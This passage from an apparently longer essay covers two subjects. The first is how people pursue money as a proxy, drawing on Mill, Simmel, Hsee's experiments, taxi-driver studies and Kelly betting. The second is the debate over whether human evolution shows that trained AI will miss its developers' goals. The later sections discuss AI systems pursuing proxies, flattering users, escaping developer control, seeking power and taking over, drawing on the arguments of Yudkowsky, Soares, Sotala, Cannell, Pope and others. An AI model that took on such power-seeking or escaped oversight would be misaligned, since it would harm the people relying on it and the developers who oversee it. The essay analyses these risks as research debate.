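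One couple can also sustain a larger family than every couple could at once. If every couple had five children who all survived and did the same, the population would grow 39-fold in four generations, and housing, land and good jobs would become scarce long before then. The Swedes with large families raised them in a population where most people had small ones. But selection depends on how many descendants people leave relative to others alive at the same time, so this limit on the whole population gives no individual a reproductive reason to stop at two.

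## Money: sought beyond its use and left unearned when useful

In Kaplan's account of small families, parents still seek wealth and status although these no longer bring them more descendants. But people also want money for their own purposes, such as a home, safety or time off. It is a separate question how closely the effort they put into getting money matches its usefulness for those purposes. Money is a good test case because it has almost no use except in exchange.

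### How money becomes an end

According to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its whole worth lies in what it buys. But people keep getting what they want with money, so they come to associate it with satisfaction, and many end up wanting it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires that money could satisfy fade.

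Mill thought that people come to love power, fame and virtue the same way they come to love money. He considered this useful on the whole, because it gives people lasting pleasures they weren't born with.

Mill discussed money to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people desire. He claimed that for someone who loves money, having it becomes part of happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts Mill's own argument, because if people desire money for itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they desire. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect Mill's explanation of how the desire arises.

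The explanation is plausible partly because money is new. Coins are less than three thousand years old, so natural selection has had little time to shape a desire for them in particular, whereas a learned association can form within one lifetime.

Mill doesn't explain why people grow more attached to money than to other means, such as bus tickets. The German sociologist Georg Simmel tried to explain this in *Philosophy of Money* (1900). He argued that most goals take many steps to reach, and people work best when they concentrate on the next step, so they can easily lose sight of the goal. He considered money the most extreme example of a means becoming an end. It has no purpose of its own, so it can be a step towards almost anything.

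Simmel also pointed out that a sum of money is worth slightly more than any one thing it could buy, because its owner can still choose what to buy. Someone who has saved more than they plan to spend may want the freedom to make plans later.

If Simmel is right that people lose sight of the goal, reminding them of it should weaken their pursuit of money. But a reminder should make little difference to someone who already wants money for its own sake. Psychologists have run experiments that come close to testing this.

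### Choosing by points

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as money or points, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. Hsee and colleagues compared people's choices with and without a medium, keeping the consequences the same.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to get vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Other students faced the same choice, but the shorter task earned them 60 points and the longer one 100. They could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer task.

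The only use for the extra 40 points was to get the flavour that most students in the first group had passed up. Satiation can't explain the difference, because both groups could get the same amount of ice cream. A wish to own points can't easily explain it either, because the students had to give them up. Some students may have inferred that the pistachio was better because it required more points. That would be reasonable for an unfamiliar product, but most people already know whether they like pistachio, so the result looks more like an error.

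Hsee and colleagues attribute such choices to three illusions. In one, the points can make an option look better than it is, as they did here. In another, they can make an uncertain reward look certain, for example when a task is sure to earn tickets but the tickets only give entry to a prize draw.

The third illusion, which matters most for money, is that a medium can make diminishing returns look constant. An employee on an hourly wage earns the same amount in the fiftieth hour of the week as in the first, although the last hour's pay may buy something much less important. If the employee watches the pay instead of what it buys, each hour seems equally worthwhile. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite related evidence that people respond to the figure on their payslip even when its purchasing power stays the same.

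It is unclear how robust the effect is. In *Means versus Ends*, Hsieh (2013) tested it on 69 people. Each first read an article arguing either that markets can change or that their nature is fixed. They then imagined buying a savings certificate at one of two bank branches. The branch five minutes away offered a $100 bonus immediately, and the one six minutes away offered $150 after three years. Some participants saw the same offers with 100 or 150 points attached.

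| Article the participants read | Chose $150 later, without points | Chose $150 later, with points |
|---|---|---|
| Markets can change | 16% | 53% |
| Markets are fixed | 50% | 42% |

Hsieh predicted this pattern, on the theory that people who believe in change focus more on how they get something and less on what they get. But each of the four groups had only about 17 people, and the two articles led to very different choices even without points. The experiment shows that points can sway some people, but not that those people chose badly, since waiting three years for $150 instead of taking $100 earns a return of about 14% a year.

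### Earning more than anyone can use

*Overearning* (2013), by Hsee and three colleagues, describes experiments in which participants had none of the usual reasons to save, such as retirement, emergencies or children.

*Why You're Working Too Hard* (Chicago Booth Review, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. They could eat their chocolates in the next phase, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

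The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. HuffPost reports that they had predicted they would eat 3.75, so they didn't overestimate their appetites. The low earners earned 2.5, fewer than they thought they could eat.

*Overearning* concludes that people tend to work until they are tired, whether or not they have enough, and so do about the same amount of work at any rate of pay. The rate seems to have made some difference, since high earners averaged about 214 noises and low earners 300. But the high earners needed only 86 noises to earn what they ate.

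The participants may have had other goals. Some may have enjoyed collecting chocolates or thought the experimenters wanted them to keep pressing, and the leftovers did them no harm. In another experiment, earning too much left people worse off. Participants earned jokes, which were then all shown on a screen within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, because anyone who earned many more had too little time to read each one.

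| Before earning | Jokes earned | Average time for each joke |
|---|---|---|
| Participants got no prompt | 11.3 | 16 seconds |
| Participants thought about how many they wanted | 6.9 | 26 seconds |

The participants who had thought about it were also significantly happier at the end. The prompt gave them no new information and didn't change the rewards, so the extra work in the other group was probably an error. Someone who loved accumulating jokes would have had no reason to stop at seven. The result is a better fit for Simmel's idea that people lose sight of the goal than for Mill's idea that the means has become a goal in itself. *Overearning* also reports that people could be happier when the researchers prevented them from earning too much.

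Participants worked for only a few minutes, though, and couldn't keep their rewards. Someone deciding whether to retire has months to think about it, and probably has friends who will ask what the money is for. On the other hand, money doesn't spoil, so excess savings never become as obvious as a pile of uneaten chocolates. Hsee told *Chicago Booth Review* that the results might apply to real life, but that he doesn't claim they apply directly.

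### Taxi drivers who go home early

People can also pass up money that would be easy to earn. Taxi drivers are useful for studying this because many choose their own hours and their hourly earnings vary from day to day. A driver who wants to earn a given amount in as few hours as possible should drive longer on good days and go home early on bad ones.

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1996), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, concluded that many drivers do the opposite. They proposed that drivers set a loose daily income target and stop working when they reach it. The table compares such a target with two other plans for a driver who earns $40 an hour on a good day and $20 on a bad one.

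| Plan | Hours on the good day | Hours on the bad day | Total hours | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $300 each day | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | $600 |
| Work the same hours each day | 10 | 10 | 20 | $600 |
| Work longer on the good day | 12 | 6 | 18 | $600 |

The driver with a daily target works four and a half hours longer than necessary for the same income.

In two of the three samples Camerer and colleagues studied, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when hourly earnings were higher. For inexperienced drivers, the average elasticity was about −1, so when hourly earnings were 10% higher, they worked about 10% fewer hours and took home roughly the same amount.

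Satiation is an unlikely explanation. A good day adds very little to a driver's lifetime income, so it should barely reduce the usefulness of the next dollar. The economist Henry Farber makes this argument in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* and expects the hours a driver has already worked to matter much more than the money earned so far. A daily target would therefore normally be an error, though it could be a sensible rule for drivers who know they would otherwise go home early every day.

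But most drivers may not have such targets. One difficulty is that researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked, so a record that overstates a driver's hours makes the day look both longer and worse paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated the analysis with far better data, drawn from every taxi trip in New York City from 2009 to 2013. He found that drivers tend to work more when they can earn more, whether or not they expected the opportunity. In a leading version of the target theory, drivers adjust their targets to the earnings they expect, so only unexpectedly high earnings should make them stop early. But only about an eighth of the daily variation in hourly earnings was unexpected.

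The records covered about 900 million trips, and Farber analysed a sample of them, according to the blog Decision Science News. He also used them to test the popular explanation that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early and go home. He found that hourly earnings are no higher when it rains. Fewer drivers work then because driving is less pleasant, so they are weighing money against comfort.

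Farber's data are much stronger evidence about drivers in general, and they don't support the idea that most drivers have daily targets, though some may. Drivers' responses varied widely, but he found few who worked substantially less when earnings were higher. New drivers who stayed in the job became more responsive to earnings as they gained experience, which suggests that some had been making a mistake.

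### How lottery winners change their work

A lottery prize makes people need the next dollar less, but unlike a raise, it doesn't make each hour of work pay more. If people work entirely for what money buys, a large prize should lead them to work less.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, or roughly 10,000 kronor for someone who won a million. The drop came quickly, lasted for years, and was similar across sexes and ages. Using a model, the researchers estimate that a 20-year-old would give up about 17 kronor of lifetime earnings for every 100 won, and a 60-year-old about 4.

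Americans seem to respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records of lottery winners to estimate that an extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduces earnings from work by about 50 cents. Households with higher incomes cut their earnings by more.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of the whole prize and the second is a share of the yearly income a prize could provide. Both studies found that people work less when they need money less, so most people don't simply earn until they are tired. The reduction looks like partial satiation. Many winners who keep working may have good reasons, since most prizes won't pay for a lifetime of leisure and some people like their jobs. A winner who keeps a dull job only out of habit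 would be making a mistake, but researchers can't identify such people from tax records.

### Do markets keep those who maximize wealth?

Money can also be a selector's objective. Investors who do well have more to invest, and those who lose everything drop out, so a financial market tends to keep those who grow rich. This may seem to imply that the survivors will be people who maximize their expected wealth.

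A bet shows why this doesn't follow. In each round, an investor can stake any fraction *f* of their wealth and wins with probability 0.6. A win adds the amount staked and a loss removes it, so each unit staked gains 0.2 units on average. To maximize expected wealth, the investor should stake everything in every round.

After 20 rounds, this strategy multiplies wealth by 1.2^20, or about 38.3, on average. But the investor has money left only after winning all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.00004. The average is high because an investor who wins every round ends with more than a million times the starting amount.

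Over a long series of rounds, about 60% will be wins, so wealth grows at an average rate per round of approximately

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when

0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*),

which gives *f* = 0.2. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time leads to long-run growth of about 2% a round. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly rule, after the physicist John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

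| Fraction staked | Average wealth after 20 rounds | Wealth after 12 wins and 8 losses | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.19 | 1.50 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 38.34 | 0 | Certain ruin |

With twelve wins, the most likely result, an investor who stakes 40% loses money, even though their wealth more than quadruples on average.

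Selection can take many rounds to favour the Kelly rule over staking everything. Suppose a million investors start with one unit of wealth each and stake everything on separate bets. After 20 rounds, about 37 of them will have any money left, and together they will hold about 38 million units. A million investors who stake 20% each round will together hold only about 2.2 million, so most of the money will belong to a few people who took absurd risks. After 30 rounds, however, there is about an 80% chance that everyone who staked everything will have lost it all. If they all bet on the same event, such as a rise in house prices, the first loss ruins them all.

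In the long run, then, selection removes those who maximize expected wealth. But the survivors don't need to have growth as a goal, because someone who stakes 20% out of habit does just as well as someone who has worked out the formula. An investor can also fall behind without making a mistake. If someone values wealth *w* at −1/*w*, so that losses hurt a great deal, the stake that best serves their objective is about 10%. With that stake, they will fall behind a Kelly investor by about half a percent a round.

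In this example the odds are fixed. In a real market, investors trade with one another, so prices depend on who has the money. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled such a market in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), with each asset paying out in only one possible state of the world.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two investors divide all their invested wealth between heads and tails in every round. Those who backed the right side share the pot in proportion to their stakes. One investor always puts 60% on heads and the other always puts 50%. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the coin lands heads, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it lands tails. These are the same factors as in the Kelly bet, so the first investor gains about 2% a round on the second. If they start with equal wealth, the first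 will have about 7.5 times as much after 100 rounds with 60 heads.

Blume and Easley proved that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, the investor whose division comes closest to the true probabilities eventually owns almost everything. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which in this example is the 2% a round that the second investor loses. An investor with correct beliefs who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will choose a division that matches the true probabilities exactly. But an investor with correct beliefs and a different attitude to risk can lose out to a misinformed one whose division happens to be closer.

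Their later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), lets investors choose how much to save. It assumes that people can trade on every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Loosely, a cautious investor can save more to make up for lower returns. Among equally patient investors, those with correct beliefs drive out those whose beliefs stay wrong.

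When investors differ in patience, the simplest version of the model gives each of them a score:

ln β − *I*.

Here β is how much the investor values consumption next round relative to consumption now, and *I* is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the investor's beliefs. The investor with the highest score survives, and the others' share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

In the coin example, an investor who knows the true odds and has a β of 0.95 scores −0.051. Another who wrongly believes the coin is fair but has a β of 0.98 scores −0.040. The patient investor with the wrong belief therefore takes over the market. This market selects for putting off spending, even though everyone in it wants wealth only for consumption.

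The result can fail when people can't trade on some events. Being too optimistic about an asset may then lead an investor to save more and outlast someone with accurate beliefs.

Even where the theorem holds, selection can take a very long time. An investor who believes that a coin lands heads 55% of the time falls behind an equally patient one who knows the true figure by only about 0.5% a round. At that rate, the first investor's wealth relative to the second's would take about 900 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. That is less than four years if there is a round every working day, but longer than almost any family fortune has lasted if there is one round a year. New investors also keep arriving with money from wages and inheritances, and many know no more than those who went broke.

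Farber found signs of a faster kind of selection among taxi drivers, since new drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to leave the industry. But drivers can stay in the industry without taking every chance to earn, and many who stayed still avoided driving in the rain.

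## Whether human evolution shows that selection misses its target

A market can keep the investors whose wealth grows fastest without making growth their goal. Natural selection likewise produced people who mostly don't aim to spread their genes, and some researchers treat this as evidence about artificial intelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
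2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Training an AI system is like natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So a trained AI system will probably not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue.

Critics have attacked all three premises. Some also think the human example supports only the weaker conclusion that a mismatch is possible.

### Contraception, sperm banks and children without DNA

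Yudkowsky made the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness, and that the separation came much later, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, changed people's lives faster than selection could respond. Kaj Sotala later criticized this passage in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

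In the same year his colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a writer called TekhneMakre, quotes Soares's comparison with evolution. Apes eat because they are hungry, and they couldn't work out how eating affects the spread of their genes. Humans can, but instead of choosing their meals on that basis, they went on enjoying good food and invented condoms.

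Yudkowsky and Soares developed the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, points out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, donors would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than to become donors, and most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children.

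In a thought experiment on the same page, doctors can replace all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The treatment makes the person immune to every illness and adds years of healthy life, without changing their personality or otherwise harming them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would eventually accept it. They conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating DNA.

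*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, adds a point about timing to the models in which wanting other things makes up for an agent's poor information. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. But its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain that could make such a plan, so selection favoured those that wanted to hide nuts.

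Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, also takes the easiest route to better behaviour, regardless of which drives it creates along the way. They compare AI developers to natural selection, not to an engineer who designs each part for a purpose.

### Did selection optimize humans for fitness?

Sotala thinks it is misleading to say that selection optimizes for fitness. In one of his examples, a breeder who likes light moths starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light colour and 80 copies of a variant for dark. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. Each parent contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

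| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | New copies for each old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The last column gives each variant's fitness. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. Sotala argues that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

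The traits that selection favours also keep changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because birds overlooked them, and when the air cleared, light moths became common again. Some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote, which gives them an advantage until all their surviving neighbours are immune. Selection then favours bacteria that save energy by making neither. Once none are immune, the poison is useful again. A developer who trains a program to classify pictures, by contrast, rewards the same thing throughout training. Sotala therefore expects a trained AI to stick to its goal more reliably than humans would stick to fitness.

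Some of the biology literature supports him on the definition. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution doesn't need to mention fitness. But philosophers still disagree about how to define selection. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler describes one camp that defines it by differences in fitness and another that defines it by the effects of particular traits.

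In a comment on Sotala's essay, leogao accepts that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but thinks the two moth cases differ. The breeder starts with a preferred colour and chooses which moths breed in order to get it. In nature, dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better. If selection favours whichever colour is safer at the time, survival and reproduction describe its target better than any colour does.

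Leogao compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that wins early in training may lose later, once the opponents have learned to counter it, but the objective is still to win. Sotala answers that bacteria first gain by making the poison and then by not making it, which is more like rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and then for losing. This analogy seems mistaken, because making poison corresponds to a tactic, not to winning, and a tactic can go from good to bad without any change in what counts as winning.

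The argument doesn't require the word "fitness", because it depends only on the point that people still have desires that once led to more surviving children but now lead to fewer. Sotala agrees with this, and that a trained AI might therefore behave differently from what its developers intended once conditions change. He objects to the stronger claim that human behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured and that we should expect AI behaviour to stray just as far.

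Other species also challenge the idea of a single target. Evolution produced bacteria and trees, which don't want anything and far outnumber people. The discussion under *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises the question of why this should matter. It probably doesn't matter for the argument about AI, because that argument concerns the one lineage whose members can think about their own fitness.

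### Do humans pursue it?

The example of contraception suggests that people once wanted only sex and had children as a result, until technology separated the two. Sotala replies that sex was never enough, because a baby dies unless someone wants to keep it alive, and that people have always had ways to limit their families. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Foragers who have to carry their young children prefer small families, while farmers who can put children to work prefer large ones.

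On this account, selection gave people many wants, including one for children, and a flexible way of weighing them against one another. People today still have those wants and still weigh them. Leogao agrees, but doesn't think this rebuts the claim that selection misses its target. That claim requires only that the old wants now have different results, not that humans have acquired new ones.

The infanticide figures don't show that foragers were neglecting their fitness, either. A mother who tries to carry two infants through the jungle may lose both, so killing one could leave her with more surviving descendants. The same reasoning doesn't explain the small Swedish families, because Swedes who had more children still had more descendants generations later.

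Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also defends humanity's record. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur cities, but we have found none. He admits that our own survival is weak evidence, because we couldn't discuss the question if we were extinct. The lack of ruins doesn't have this problem, because we could still have existed to find them.

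TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose that microbes without a gene leave one descendant each per generation, and those with it leave 1.1. The gene also makes a poison that harms every microbe nearby. Once the gene is everywhere, carriers leave only 0.55 descendants each, and a microbe without it would leave 0.5. Selection still favours the gene, although the population is shrinking by 45% every generation.

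Cannell answers that species and local groups also compete, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. TekhneMakre accepts that such competition occurs but thinks that nearly all of the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. Most biologists would agree with TekhneMakre on this point. Cannell's other answer is better. He compares human evolution with AI that leaves humanity extinct, and a species of eight billion is not a total failure by any measure of evolutionary success.

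But a high score doesn't show that the agent shares the objective. For example, an accountant who plans to rob his firm may first spend years making it richer. TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that a larger population was one result of the power it gave them. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do with power they no longer need for something else.

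Lasting a long time is weak evidence of what an agent wants, because nearly any capable agent has a use for survival and resources. This is a problem for widening the target further to include whatever lasts, even ideas and tools. By that standard, humanity would succeed if it spread to other stars, even without its genes. So would an AI system that lasted long after its developers lost control of it, which would be no comfort to them. And if we choose the target after seeing the result, as TekhneMakre complains, no selection process can miss.

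Some people seem to want as many descendants as they can get. In the dialogue, Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to succeed as sperm donors, some of whom have committed serious crimes to do so. TekhneMakre accepts these cases, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but considers them very rare. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of these men mainly want to beat the competition, and would compete just as hard over children without DNA if such children became the norm.

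*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects to the thought experiment about DNA. In the sense that matters for evolution, a gene is a unit of inheritance, and DNA is only the molecule that carries it. An animal could make several extra copies of its DNA in every cell with few extra resources, but selection doesn't favour this, because the copies don't produce more animals with the same traits. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits. The essay argues that this is the same as caring about passing on genes.

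The objection works if treated children can pass on their parents' traits by some other means, because the traits would then continue in a new material. Natural selection has only ever acted on genes made of nucleic acids, so its history doesn't show whether this counts as success. But if the treatment ended inheritance altogether, and parents still wanted it for their children's health, they would be putting their children ahead of their genes on either definition.

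### A thousand children he will never meet

Suppose a clinic offers a man a thousand genetic children. Other families will bring them up well, he will never meet them, and the procedure will take one afternoon. By accepting, he would pass on about 500 copies of each gene, compared with one copy for a father of two.

If he believes the offer and refuses, he isn't trying to maximize his fitness. Someone trying to do that would give up far more than an afternoon for what he was offered. An ordinary mistake about means can't explain the refusal, because he has been told exactly what he would get.

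A man who refuses may still care about his genes. He may think that a father owes his children more than an afternoon of his time, or worry that two of them will meet and fall in love. He may share TekhneMakre's revulsion at a humanity made up of copies of himself. Or he may strongly want descendants but be satisfied with two, so that another thousand would add nothing. The offer also leaves out almost everything that people enjoy about being parents.

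Changing the offer would separate some of these possibilities.

| New offer | What his choice would help to show |
|---|---|
| The thousand children will be born anyway, and he decides whether they carry his genes or a stranger's | Whether he cares about his genes at all |
| He can have one child he will never meet | Whether he wants some descendants but not a large number |
| He can bring up two children who have no genetic link to him | Whether being a parent is enough for him |

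Even these answers could be misleading. In the first case, he might pick the stranger's genes to avoid feeling responsible for the children, or pick his own out of vanity.

Accepting the original offer would be ambiguous too, because he might want to help couples who can't conceive, or to have more children than anyone he knows. He would be raising his fitness either way, but he would count as pursuing fitness only if he would give up those other goals when they stopped spreading his genes.

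His choice is also weak evidence of how well his wants served his ancestors' fitness. None of them received an offer like this, so selection could not favour those who would have accepted. Wanting children one can hold and look after may have been close to ideal when there was no other way to have any.

Selection might correct the mismatch if such offers became common. Suppose 100 men in a million accept because each carries one copy of a rare gene variant, and the others have two children each. The 100 men would father 100,000 of about 2.1 million children. Half of those 100,000 would inherit the variant, so carriers would go from one in 10,000 men to about one in 42 children in one generation.

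Cannell counts this kind of correction as one of evolution's safeguards. The calculation is generous, since a single gene is unlikely to have such an effect and a real clinic would soon run out of willing families. One of his readers adds that technology and culture may change faster than selection can change people. An AI developer might not have even one generation to correct a mistake if the system that went wrong was powerful enough to prevent the correction.

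### Is training an AI like natural selection?

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and gradient descent have very different structures. Animals learn throughout their lives, taking billions of learning steps per generation, but what they learned is lost when they die. Selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits the next generation starts with. Gradient descent directly changes the network that will act, and the network keeps what it learns.

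Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly by evolution's standards. To reproduce that growth for the same reasons, a developer would have to build a system that learns on its own to pursue a goal with no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the training process has, and let it run unsupervised.

One could reply that these conditions look less strange for the industry as a whole, because many companies start new training runs, each with its own reward function, and nobody supervises them all. Even so, Pope has a good case that the speed of human progress is poor evidence about the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't by itself show that a trained system will want what its developers want. In a comment under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he says he also rejects attempts to defend evolution as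 a guide to other aspects of AI.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* applies the difference in structure to goals. Selection shapes a genome, which has to build a brain that works wherever the animal grows up. It is hard to see how DNA could specify a wish to spread a particular molecule. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer who chose only a network's layout and learning speed and hoped that the right goals would develop. Developers adjust the network itself, so evolution's failure at a much harder task is very weak evidence that they will fail.

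A reader of the essay suggests comparing AI training with learning within a human lifetime, in which the brain's reward system shapes a person's values. This process works more like AI training than evolution does, but the comparison supports a less definite conclusion because people with similar reward systems grow up to value very different things.

AI training also differs from human evolution in when the concept of the goal appears. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection couldn't favour those who wanted it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and probably has some concept of what its developers want before they start rewarding it for being helpful. The developers may therefore be able to directly reinforce a desire for what they want. But having the concept isn't enough, since people who learn about fitness today don't start to want it. They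 already have other desires by then, and the same could be true of an AI if its early training had given it drives of its own.

Selective breeding is in some ways a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders know what they want, look at the results and change their methods when something goes wrong. If people had bred humans for friendliness over thousands of generations, those humans would quite likely be very friendly, at least within the range of abilities the breeders had seen.

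But breeders can select only for what they can observe, as the example of healthy dogs and attractive coats showed. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have the same problem. The training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well. They think this is why chatbots tend to flatter their users, which they compare to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. Dogs also never become cleverer than their breeders, so breeding provides no evidence about what happens when an AI becomes cleverer than its developers.

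Whichever comparison is best, direct evidence should count for more. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war. But it would be absurd to rely on that figure for a war already under way, when there are reports from the war itself. Researchers can now train AI systems and test how they behave in new conditions, so the analogy with evolution is worth much less than it was in 2005, when there was little else to go on.

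The essay still accepts evolution as proof that selecting for a criterion can produce an agent that doesn't aim to meet it. Humans are a real example, but one example isn't enough to make the outcome probable for a different process.

### Would partial care be good enough?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether humans maximize their fitness. Almost nobody in the debate thinks that most humans do, and Cannell himself calls it true but uninteresting that individuals often fail to. The second is whether humans care about their fitness at all. This is harder to answer, because many people want children who resemble them in some way, but few have any feelings about their DNA. The third is whether an AI that cared about people only as much as humans care about their fitness would treat people well.

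Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that cared about friendliness the way humans care about fitness would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. This would satisfy the AI but give people something they had never wished for. Even if a few AI systems did care a little about people themselves, the best result Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine is a small reserve for a few humans, while the rest of the universe's resources go to something pointless.

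How much a little care is worth depends partly on how quickly an agent's other purposes run into diminishing returns. Suppose an AI controls all resources and gives human welfare one hundredth of the weight it gives its own projects. If *x* is the share it spends on its projects and *y* the share it spends on people, it might maximize any of these sums:

| What the AI maximizes | Share spent on people |
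|---|---|
| *x* + 0.01*y* | Nothing |
| √*x* + 0.01√*y* | 0.01% |
| ln *x* + 0.01 ln *y* | 1% |

In the first row, a unit spent on the AI's own projects is always worth a hundred times as much to it as a unit spent on people, so people get nothing, however much there is. In the last row they get about 1%, which could be more than humanity has ever had if the AI controls a large part of the galaxy. The example assumes that the AI cares about human welfare itself. If it cares about a proxy, such as the number of people who report being satisfied, a larger share might not do people any good.

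Cannell puts more weight on the number of agents. Selection never made every human want descendants, yet the species prospered because the exceptions made little difference overall. He expects individual failures to matter just as little in a world with many AI systems that limit one another. He is much less confident if the first powerful system takes over. He compares that to one medieval person seizing the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still be reasonably good for human genetic fitness. He considers the remaining risk high, though he thinks such an AI takeover is unlikely.

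Sotala's optimism depends on what we think AI training resembles. Selection favoured people who looked after their children, and most parents still do so, even with contraception, money and television to distract them. The human record is encouraging if training an AI to care about people is like selecting for parental love, but discouraging if it is like selecting for fitness, because people wanted something other than fitness from the start.

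The parents in the thought experiment replace their child's DNA because they love the child, so the treatment is very good for the child and does nothing for the DNA. People would be safe with an AI that cared about them as those parents care about the child, but not with one that cared about something that had only correlated with their welfare during training.

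## From usefulness to pursuit: the argument for instrumental convergence

An AI system that cared very little about people might still leave them alone if it had no use for anything they have. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, the system probably would have a use for what they have. His thesis depends on inferring what an agent will do from what would help it.

### The step from useful to likely

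Bostrom makes both claims in one sentence when he writes that some things are useful for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish.

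Bostrom connects usefulness to pursuit through intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But noticing this only gives the agent a reason to pursue it, and other reasons can outweigh that one.

Gallow writes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

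The same thing can happen to an agent with only one goal. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of achieving it, and a certain resource would raise that to 90%. Trying to get the resource takes time, which lowers the agent's chance by ten percentage points whether or not the attempt works.

| Chance that the attempt works | Chance of achieving the goal after trying | Chance without trying |
|---|---|---|
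| 10% | 44% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% | 50% |

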